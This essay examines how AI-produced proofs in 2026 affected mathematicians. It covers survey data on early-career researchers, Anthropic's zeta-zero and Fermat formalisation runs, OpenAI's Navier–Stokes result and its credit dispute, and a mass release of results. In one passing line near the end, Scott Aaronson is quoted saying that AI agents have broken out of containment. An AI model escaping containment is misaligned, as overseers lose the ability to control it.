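Harris takes his title from an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which heavy reliance on AI agents can eventually destroy all human knowledge. Roughly, people who let an agent solve their problems stop learning, and everyone else loses what they would have passed on. Something similar could happen to a community of people who do mathematics for pleasure. Let *x* be the share of today's mathematicians who carry on. Suppose that each gets some private pleasure from it, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the group, plus a benefit *sx* from the company of the others, and carries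 on if the total is at least *c*, the cost in effort and discouragement. Then

$$x = 1-c+sx,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1-c}{1-s}.$$

Now let AI raise *c* by 0.1, starting each time from a group in which 80% carry on. The numbers are invented:

| Weight of company, *s* | Share who carry on before | Share who carry on after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 30% |
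| 0.9 | 80% | Nobody |

In every row, discouragement alone drives away 10% of the original group, and any further losses are people who leave because others have left. For only "very, very few" to remain, as Borretti predicts, the losses would have to be close to those in the bottom two rows. Mathematics has had losses like these at least once, when graduate students left foliations because of Thurston, but those students only had to move to another branch of the subject.

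*Math after AI*, by Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, likewise says that mathematicians have different motives but that none would stick with the profession if they didn't find the process satisfying. He adds that salaries for pure research date only from the seventeenth century onwards. Fermat had a day job in the law and Newton ran the Royal Mint, so mathematics could outlast the research salary. But the one constant Barak finds since Archimedes is a community of peers, which rather supports Borretti's point about company. Even Fermat, who published almost nothing, wrote constantly to other mathematicians and liked to taunt them with problems.

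Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, offers consolation to people who feel that AI has robbed them. Benjamin Collas works at Kyoto University and leads an international network for the CNRS, the French national research agency. He divides discovery into priority, which means being first, and what he calls the journey, a person's own passage from confusion to understanding. Machines can be first, but the journey belongs to whoever makes it, and somebody else discovered nearly everything that any mathematician understands anyway.

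This is true, but many people want both. DeepTech's Chinese news report *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) mentions an Italian mathematician who had worked independently on the Riemann hypothesis for almost 12 years. When news of the AI proof came in November, he rushed out his unfinished manuscript, so he evidently still cared about being first.

### The mood from July to November

In July Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Howlett (2026) reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that Tao thought mathematicians should first ask themselves why they do mathematics at all. But a reporter for Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 people at the congress and was surprised to find many of them optimistic (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*).

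On September 8th OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Two days later Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math, gave a talk at Berkeley to about 150 students, postdocs and professors. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), he warned that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. "You need to brace," he said. The audience was angry, and he couldn't get through a slide without more questions. When Ono said that mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid such a future, a student with trembling hands asked what his very best was. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the exchange on Mastodon and wanted to know what Ono had answered, since the article didn't include it.

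The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he expected never again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". This is the loss of usefulness that Borretti had in mind. Others enjoyed using AI. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) called it "a fantastic tool" for someone at his career stage. He had used it to prove new theorems and proofread exams, but he also worried about what mathematicians might lose irreversibly.

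His remark about his career stage matters because the reaction depended a good deal on who already had a permanent job. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, published a letter from an undergraduate who had wanted an academic career and now felt "lost in life completely". Lozano-Robledo feared losing a whole generation of mathematicians, and reported that students who had been heading for graduate school were considering other careers, even law. He advised students to keep calm and carry on studying, and acknowledged that this was easier to say with tenure. The anxiety had begun before the summer. In February, Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026) printed a similar letter from a young reader who feared becoming useless but was sure that AI wouldn't take away the pleasure of understanding.

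By late October, the shock had led to meetings. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) describes one at the Royal Society in London that drew about 700 people online and 300 in person, with standing room only. Luckhurst found the mood serious but not entirely gloomy. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) told an audience in November that "everyone is anxious" and that mathematics will continue to thrive.

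### What the survey measured

These are anecdotes, mostly about people who chose to speak up. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, collected something closer to data. The three, from MIT's mathematics department, received answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, between 17 September and 8 October. They found that 69.9% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives more of the figures:

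| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |

Brandenberger and colleagues warn that their survey was informal. They sent the form through colleagues and group chats, so people with strong feelings were probably more likely to fill it in. Nearly all the answers came before OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions on 6 October.

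Young scientists' plans to stay in academia can also fall sharply for reasons other than AI. *Before the Exodus?* describes a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists after the changes to American research funding in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Mathematicians have had funding troubles too, and may have blamed AI for some of the effects.

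The figure most relevant to Borretti's claim is the 77% who felt less motivated, but the question didn't separate the pleasure of mathematics from the prospect of a job. The written comments are more informative, and several describe AI spoiling the company of colleagues, as Borretti complained it had in software. One lab had agreed to work on its problems in the traditional way, with little AI, but a visiting student who heard about the work privately sent the head of the lab an AI-generated proof of one of them. Another respondent had stopped listing open problems at the end of papers, for fear that somebody would give them to a model. A third said professors had several times sent them AI-generated proofs to check, and felt downgraded "from collaborator to machine checker".

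Amateurs could try to keep AI out by agreement, but a single visitor with a prompt can use up a problem for everybody.

Other respondents wouldn't need much protection. One had found it exciting to push the frontier forward, but mainly wanted to know the answers and didn't mind where they came from. Another thought that people who quit because AI is better at research can't really believe that mathematics is beautiful in itself. The eighth cope describes people like these, but the survey can't show how common they are.

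According to DeepTech, the young mathematicians ranked deep understanding and beauty ahead of solving problems as reasons for doing mathematics, which at first seems to support the cope. Yet more than half said they wouldn't want a mathematical career if "proof digestion" became its main creative task. Proof digestion means explaining already verified proofs through talks, surveys and textbooks until other mathematicians understand them properly, so it ought to suit people who value understanding most. One respondent compared reading a finished AI proof to crossing a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but the reader has never touched the rock walls of the valley, and so doesn't know why the bridge has to be where it is. The comparison suggests why digestion doesn't suit such people. This respondent comes to understand mathematics through the search for a proof, which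 digestion leaves out.

The same comment suggests that amateurs could carry on by looking for proofs without checking whether a machine already has them. People enjoy crosswords even though the setters know all the answers. But crossword solvers don't usually train for ten years first, as mathematicians do, and somebody generally has to pay for that training.

### Who would pay, and who is still applying

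Collas thinks the real danger is financial. Universities and governments pay for theorems, through grants and publication counts, and for teaching, but his table lists what pays for mathematical understanding as "Nothing, directly". AI threatens the indirect support by making theorems cheap. He still argues for paying for understanding. He cites a review of the economic evidence by Ammon Salter and Ben Martin, who found that much of the benefit of basic research reaches society through trained people, new methods and networks, and only part through published results.

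That evidence comes from a world where only people could use the results, so it may not hold in the world Borretti describes. One survey respondent said an administrator might see a choice between $2,000 of AI tokens for a professor and a postdoc at $40,000 a year. Another doubted that anybody would fund proof digestion on a large scale, and suspected that the idea appealed mainly to people with tenure.

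In October the Simons Foundation, a major private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards. DeepTech quotes a complaint from the comments on Tao's blog that this would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that most of the money would go towards working through the companies' own output. Etingof and Gerovitch instead propose judging mathematicians more by talks, discussion and work with others, and less by papers alone. That might restore some of the companionship Borretti misses, but only for people already at a university.

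Figures on how many people want to become mathematicians would be better evidence than statements of intent, but they are not yet much use. Harris mentions that the United States lost about 200 mathematics PhD places this year, but the loss came from cuts to graduate programmes, so it reflects what universities could afford rather than how many students wanted to come. Most American departments set application deadlines in December or early January, and the first full round since the summer's results is still under way.

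## August and September 2026: results found with little human direction

In his reply to the second cope, Borretti makes a testable prediction. He says that "at some point" a person who tells an AI "here's a proof checker, have fun" and pays for the tokens will get better results than a person who guides it. In August and September, Anthropic and OpenAI used AI models to work on famous problems, and people did far less of the work than usual. The models were much stronger than those in most of the published tests of taste.

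Direction includes choosing the problem and the approach, steering the work when it stalls, checking the answer and writing it up. People and models divided these jobs differently in each of the three cases below.

### The share of zeros on the line

Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic and isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, where all of them would lie if the hypothesis is true. The previous record was 41.6%.

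There are infinitely many zeros, so a percentage of them needs a definition. Let *N*(*T*) be the number of nontrivial zeros whose imaginary part is between 0 and *T*, and let *N*₀(*T*) be the number of those that are on the line. Claude's theorem is that

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{N_0(T)}{N(T)}\ge 0.672,$$

which means that the share, counted up to height *T*, can't stay noticeably below 67.2% or keep returning there as *T* grows. Unlike the computer checks of individual zeros, the theorem covers heights that no computer will reach. Progress had been slow. Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that the share is at least 40%, and in the decades since then other mathematicians had added less than two percentage points.

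Even a share of 100% wouldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explains that there could be infinitely many exceptions that are still too rare to affect the percentage. For example, only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are perfect squares, and the proportion keeps falling towards zero, so in this sense 100% of whole numbers are non-squares. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told the magazine that these methods offer no path to the hypothesis. He still thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

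Roughly, the proof sets up something that behaves like a long list of positive and negative numbers, where zeros on the line account for the positive entries and zeros off it for the negative ones. The proof estimates the sum of the entries and the sum of their squares, which together limit how many entries can be negative, even though nobody can inspect them one at a time. For example, if 100 numbers add up to 100 and their squares add up to 125, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that at least 100²/125 = 80 of them are positive. Claude's inequality is more elaborate but uses the same two kinds of total.

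Claude began with 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's arguments. Once they had a result, they searched for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found it, and proved it again from scratch. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Anthropic says Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and thinks they helped Claude overcome its initial doubt that it could make progress.

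Mathematicians became involved afterwards, partly because Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate its work. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, both at Anthropic, studied the proof and wrote a shorter version for experts. Conrey and another specialist, Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude wrote the Lean version with Eric Easley, also at Anthropic.

The proof also built on earlier work by experts. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying how the zeros are spaced, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis to use them. Aryan, and then Goldston and three co-authors, recently found ways to avoid that assumption. Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri, so the proof Goldston was checking relied on his own results.

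Of the three cases, this one supports Borretti most strongly. The person asked the model to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which was out of its reach, and the model found a better target by itself. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took this as further evidence that AI can do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". But number theorists have been raising this percentage since the 1940s because they can't prove the hypothesis, so Claude didn't need unusual taste to see that a large improvement would matter.

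Sumner's main contribution was to keep going after 650 failures. His lack of expertise may have helped, since most serious mathematicians wouldn't attempt the Riemann hypothesis at all, and a number theorist might have stopped much sooner.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, so in this case Claude's job was to formalise a known theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except for a one-line statement of the goal. A line with that content looks something like this:

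```
theorem flt (a b c n : Nat) (h : 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ 2 < n) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Claude's agents started on 7 August and finished on the evening of 17 August. They wrote about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of mathlib, and the final proof used 29,511 intermediate theorems.

The agents had a detailed proof to work from. Wiles's argument supposes there is a solution and uses it to build a certain curve. Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved that such curves correspond to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. An earlier theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that this particular curve would correspond to a kind of modular form that doesn't exist, so there can't be a solution. Claude followed a simplified account of this proof that Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor published in the 1990s. It also adapted 106 files from two human projects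 in Lean, one of them Kevin Buzzard's continuing effort to formalise the same theorem.

Even with this map, Claude's first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of what they had done and stopped working together well. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform for formalisation projects. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, credits four people with building it: Tianyi Peng (who also works at Anthropic), Shuze Chen, Kunal Marwaha and Henry Yuen, who had found one of Astra's August proofs very hard to learn from. Prove2Me keeps every statement in a shared tree that records which theorems depend on which. Agents can see what still needs proving and look up what others have finished through plain-language descriptions.

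In August, the agents had a budget and the Lean proof checker, but they succeeded only with Prove2Me, a way of organising themselves that people had designed. This is a different kind of help from pointing out which mathematics to do, and a future model might well build its own version of Prove2Me.

During the run, Peng gave occasional instructions about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", but the agents mostly directed the work themselves. They were poor at predicting how long it would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. Later, one agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to complete a step that another had estimated would take weeks.

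The agents also checked one another's statements before trying to prove them. Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement, but an agent can still waste days looking for one. On the last morning, an agent worked out a case that an earlier reviewer had only argued about, and found a counterexample to a lemma that the reviewer had approved. That evening, about 25 minutes after the last piece was accepted, somebody on the team asked whether the theorem was formalised. An agent answered that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Over the next two days, the team recompiled everything outside the platform and built it as a single project. A second program, written separately from Lean's kernel, later accepted the proof too.

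Buzzard called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement". His own project is funded until September 2029 and aims by then only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s. But his team is writing a library for people to read and reuse, and is adding the general parts to mathlib. The Anthropic team asked Claude to compare the two projects. According to that comparison, Claude's code isn't readable as mathematics and proves the big theorems only in the special cases needed for Fermat, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. When the team moved the project to a newer version of Lean and mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs.

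The agents' one-line goal was to produce a proof, and they did. Nobody had asked for general theorems or tidy files, so the agents had no reason to produce them. A person could have asked for both, and such direction matters even when the AI is better at mathematics than the person giving it. The run is also relevant to Borretti's claim that AIs will build the "cathedral of algebra" alone, because it produced an enormous amount of correct mathematics in a form that mathlib's maintainers would reject.

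### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this could happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, it equals 1/(1 − *t*) at time *t*. It reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and has no value at time 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against such growth.

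If any outside force *f* were allowed, one could simply pick a flow whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equations and choose *f* to make the two sides balance. Normally *f* would then become infinite as well, but the Millennium Prize rules, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, require the force to be smooth, with no jumps, corners or infinite spikes. The other terms in the equations therefore have to grow without limit while cancelling one another almost perfectly.

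On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had found such a flow. A fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inward and grows long and thin. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite. Proving any one of four statements, A to D, settles the official problem. OpenAI proved C and D, which say that flows can break down when a smooth force is allowed. A and B say that flows without a force always stay smooth.

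OpenAI's staff did much more steering than Sumner or Peng. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they heard a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some problems they considered easier, and gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, proving that the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without viscosity) can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. Partway through, they replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

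The successful group had about 10,000 agents and benefited from this sharing. It reached a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

### Where the Navier–Stokes approach came from

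The approach came largely from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most experts left the force out of the equations because they thought it made no important difference, and they used computer simulations to search for blowup. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised, Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to search for it by pure analysis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Córdoba jokes that he doesn't use AI because he has Martínez-Zoroa.

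Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the strategy. Write the equation of motion as *N*(*u*) = *f*, and start with a smooth flow *u*_lo and its force *f*_lo. Then add a correction that varies over much shorter distances:

$$N(u_{\mathrm{lo}}+u_{\mathrm{hi}})=f_{\mathrm{lo}}+f_{\mathrm{hi}}.$$

The trick is to choose *u*_hi so that it changes the flow a lot but requires only a tiny extra force, *f*_hi. After infinitely many rounds, each on a finer scale than the last, the flow blows up. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the tiny forces added up to a total force that was not smooth. The remaining problem was to keep it smooth.

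Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, working privately and not for Anthropic, had taken up the strategy about a year earlier, with a lot of help from AI models. On 15 August they obtained blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI. Buckmaster credited the basic idea of the research programme to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and wrote that neither he and Alpöge nor a language model had proposed the programme. He thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao already thought the method was likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.

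### The credit dispute

Buckmaster found OpenAI's use of a force suspicious because almost nobody else he knew of was working on that route, and he didn't believe a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes his account of asking whether the new model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him the model hadn't looked up user data but didn't answer his question about training. He also objected to OpenAI's proposals for sharing the credit, which left out Alpöge because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster said he wasn't accusing anyone and didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data.

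OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced its proof. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," said Sébastien Bubeck, one of its mathematicians, in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The company said neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. It acknowledged that the pair had reached the forced Euler result first and said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

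OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the point about the route. The official problem allows a force in statements C and D, and OpenAI's staff had assigned those statements to some of the groups. That explains why the agents considered a force, but not how they learned to use one so well. They could have learned this from published papers without seeing Buckmaster's drafts. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper cites Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and their collaborator Fan Zheng, and uses a strategy closely related to theirs.

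Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question about training data. It matters less for Borretti's prediction than for Buckmaster, because on either account people had worked out the approach before the run began. The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium problem was false, but it was also a form of direction, because it led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on the Millennium problems that week. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw can now be enough for somebody's agents to find it.

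The unforced Euler result is better evidence for Borretti's argument. Bubeck said the model solved the problem using a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and OpenAI's staff, who had included it almost as a warm-up, were surprised.

The proof impressed specialists more than the choice of problem did. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett for *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. He and many others wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the carefully contrived force it uses. The agents had followed the official rules exactly, but the rules allowed a result that most experts found less interesting. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster proved blowup without a force, again relying heavily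 on AI (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Scott Aaronson (2026) criticised people who played down the September result. He recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and when AI solved a Millennium problem. Both had now happened. He complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people insist that they always expected the latest achievement and promise to reconsider after the next one. This is Borretti's first cope, and Aaronson is right that sceptics had accepted a Millennium problem as a test in advance, but the test was whether AI could solve a problem that people had already chosen.

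### Who did what

The table shows how the work was divided. Its last row uses the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which is $50 per million output tokens according to Willison's figures. Both companies used internal models, so the costs indicate only the rough scale.

| | Zeta zeros | Fermat in Lean | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Sumner chose the Riemann hypothesis; Claude switched to the share of zeros | Peng | OpenAI's staff, from the Clay list |
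| Choosing the approach | Claude, combining published methods | Wiles and others, in print since the 1990s | Agents, close to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy |
| Steering | Claude, with encouragement from Sumner | Agents, with a few priorities from Peng | Staff moved agents and passed ideas between groups |
| Checking | Claude, Lean and four mathematicians | Agents, Lean and a second checker | Lean |
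| Writing up | Claude; two mathematicians wrote a short version | Claude, as code that few people could read | OpenAI's mathematicians and models |
| Output tokens | 31 million | 6 billion | 130 billion |
| Rough cost | $1,600 | $300,000 | $6.5 million |

People did the least in the middle of each run. Sumner needed no mathematics to write "keep going", and OpenAI's staff mostly made managerial decisions about where to assign their agents. By September, an AI system could produce a major result without a mathematician supplying ideas along the way. People still picked the starting problem every time, and much of each approach came from papers people had written. A model given only a proof checker and a budget can still draw on that literature, which shows what questions and methods mathematicians thought were promising. It is unknown how well AI would choose questions and methods without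 it.

Borretti's prediction is a comparison, but in none of these cases did anyone give the same model the same problem and budget twice, once with an expert's guidance and once without. OpenAI came closest, since it had many groups of agents and could have left some unguided, but it reported no such comparison, and its staff had guided the successful group. The Fermat team's failed attempts differed from its success in how the agents were organised, so comparing them shows little about the effect of mathematical direction. The companies also chose which runs to announce, as OpenAI had with its ten results.

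A fair test would need a set of open problems and random assignment of experts to some of the runs. Researchers could use Lean to count the solutions, but mathematicians who didn't know which runs had experts would have to judge whether the results were worth having. Repeating the Navier–Stokes run twenty times would cost about $130 million. Twenty runs at the price of the zeta run, ten led by a number theorist and ten by somebody like Sumner, would cost about $31,000.

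## October 2026: hundreds of results at once, and who reads them

On the evening of 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems to GitHub. It had used about 10,000 agents and a good deal of guidance from its staff for Navier–Stokes a month earlier. This time, almost every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These runs were much closer than the September ones to Borretti's picture of an AI left alone with a proof checker, though OpenAI still supplied the problems.

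Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the release in its first four days. These are mostly their counts, as of 10 October:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of those, or about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 |
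| Papers with a complete Lean proof | 42%, or about 300 |
| Papers withdrawn | 3 |
| Papers repaired | 14 |

The totals vary slightly between sources. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counted 377 results by 19 October. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives 719 papers, perhaps because OpenAI had removed three over a sign error. It also shows that the 42% is a share of the papers, not the problems. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

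### What a success rate of 9% measures

In August nobody outside OpenAI knew how many problems its model had failed on. In October the company published the number of attempts. The model got results on 372 of 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3%, or about 5.9% if only full solutions count.

The 9.3% is how often one model, using a modest amount of computing, got something worth publishing out of a particular list. A different list would give a different rate, and Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had reported 45% in an earlier announcement. The model can also do better than 9.3%, since the release's most celebrated result, on the zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing. We can't compare the rate with a human one because mathematicians don't publish lists of the problems they gave up on, but most of them would get nothing from spending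 three hours on each of 4,000 well-known problems.

The failed attempts also raise the cost of each result. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro is worth $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. A postdoc on $40,000 a year earns $11,000 in about three months.

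### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns colouring the nodes of a connected network from a list of *k* colours. Each link has a rule by which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly by trying each colour at one node and following the rules from there. The difficulty starts when even the best colouring breaks a few rules.

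Khot conjectured that for any small positive numbers ε and δ there is a *k* that makes the following task NP-hard: deciding whether a network has a colouring that obeys at least 1 − ε of the rules or has none that obeys more than δ of them, when one of the two is guaranteed. (NP-hard means that a fast method for this task would give fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, and nearly all computer scientists believe there are none.) If the conjecture is true, then for some *k* it is NP-hard even to tell networks where some colouring obeys at least 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring obeys more than 1%.

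People care about this because of what it implies for approximation. The Max Cut problem is to split a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. It is a unique game with two colours, where every rule requires the two ends of a link to have different colours. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so people settle for a method that guarantees a split nearly as good.

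Michel Goemans and David Williamson published such a method in 1995. It assigns each node an arrow in a space of many dimensions, chosen so that linked nodes point as far apart as possible overall. Then it slices the space in half at random through the centre, and the two sides become the two groups. If the arrows of two linked nodes are at an angle θ, the slice separates them with probability θ/π. The arrows had credited that link with a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, and the total score is never less than the number of links in the best split. The worst possible ratio of the two is

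$$\min_{0<\theta\le\pi}\ \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2}\approx 0.878,$$

so on average the method gets at least 87.8% of the links that the best split would get.

Nobody improved on that guarantee for three decades. Researchers had proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 94.1%, is NP-hard, which left the range between 87.8% and 94.1% open. They had also proved that if Khot's conjecture is true, guaranteeing anything above 87.8% is NP-hard, and the same kind of method is the best possible for a very large family of problems. OpenAI's model has now proved the conjecture, so those last two results hold without assuming it. Programmers can still do better on the networks they meet in practice.

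Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, heard the news from their nine-year-old son, who told her that she had been "cooked" by a robot. She has been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as Aaronson has known her. The proof has a Lean certificate, but when she started reading the paper that evening, she found that it cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply, and that its citations were often irrelevant. The main new ingredient is a strange code with a recursive construction, unlike the codes specialists normally use. She still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code.

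### A quarter of the strip without zeros

The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie in a vertical strip with real part between 0 and 1. A 199-page paper in the release proves that none has a real part above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the central line, so none has a real part below 1/8 either, which rules out a quarter of the strip. Until October, mathematicians could rule out only a thin region at each edge, which narrows higher up the strip.

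Mathematicians call this the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. It applies to every zero, unlike Claude's August theorem about the share of zeros on the central line, but it allows zeros well away from that line.

Its weight comes from the primes. Let π(*x*) be the number of primes up to *x*, and Li(*x*) the standard estimate. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, then for some constant *C*

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le C\,x^{\theta}\log x .$$

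The Riemann hypothesis would give *θ* = 1/2, and the new theorem gives 7/8. Earlier results gave no *θ* below 1. There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the new theorem limits the error in that estimate to about 10^70, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^40.

Many theorems that begin "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" need only some *θ* below 1. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that, in a sense, "the vast majority of consequences" already follow from the weaker result. The paper also covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 whose possible existence had weakened estimates about such primes for generations. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had been cautious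 in August, called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin".

The formal statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so it is easy to audit.

### Who sorted and explained the papers

The release is a good test of Borretti's replies to the third and fourth copes, because somebody had to rank hundreds of AI discoveries, explain them and fit them into the subject, and anyone could use AI models for this work.

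AI did much of the explaining, at least at first. Moshkovitz thought the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra for the proof's exact claim about its main device, and Astra assembled an answer from statements scattered through the paper. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, asked Claude for a better version of the whole proof and got one. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same before publishing. Borretti was right that AI would teach this mathematics, but he also predicted that nobody would turn up to learn it, and one of the leading experts was reading the paper on the first evening.

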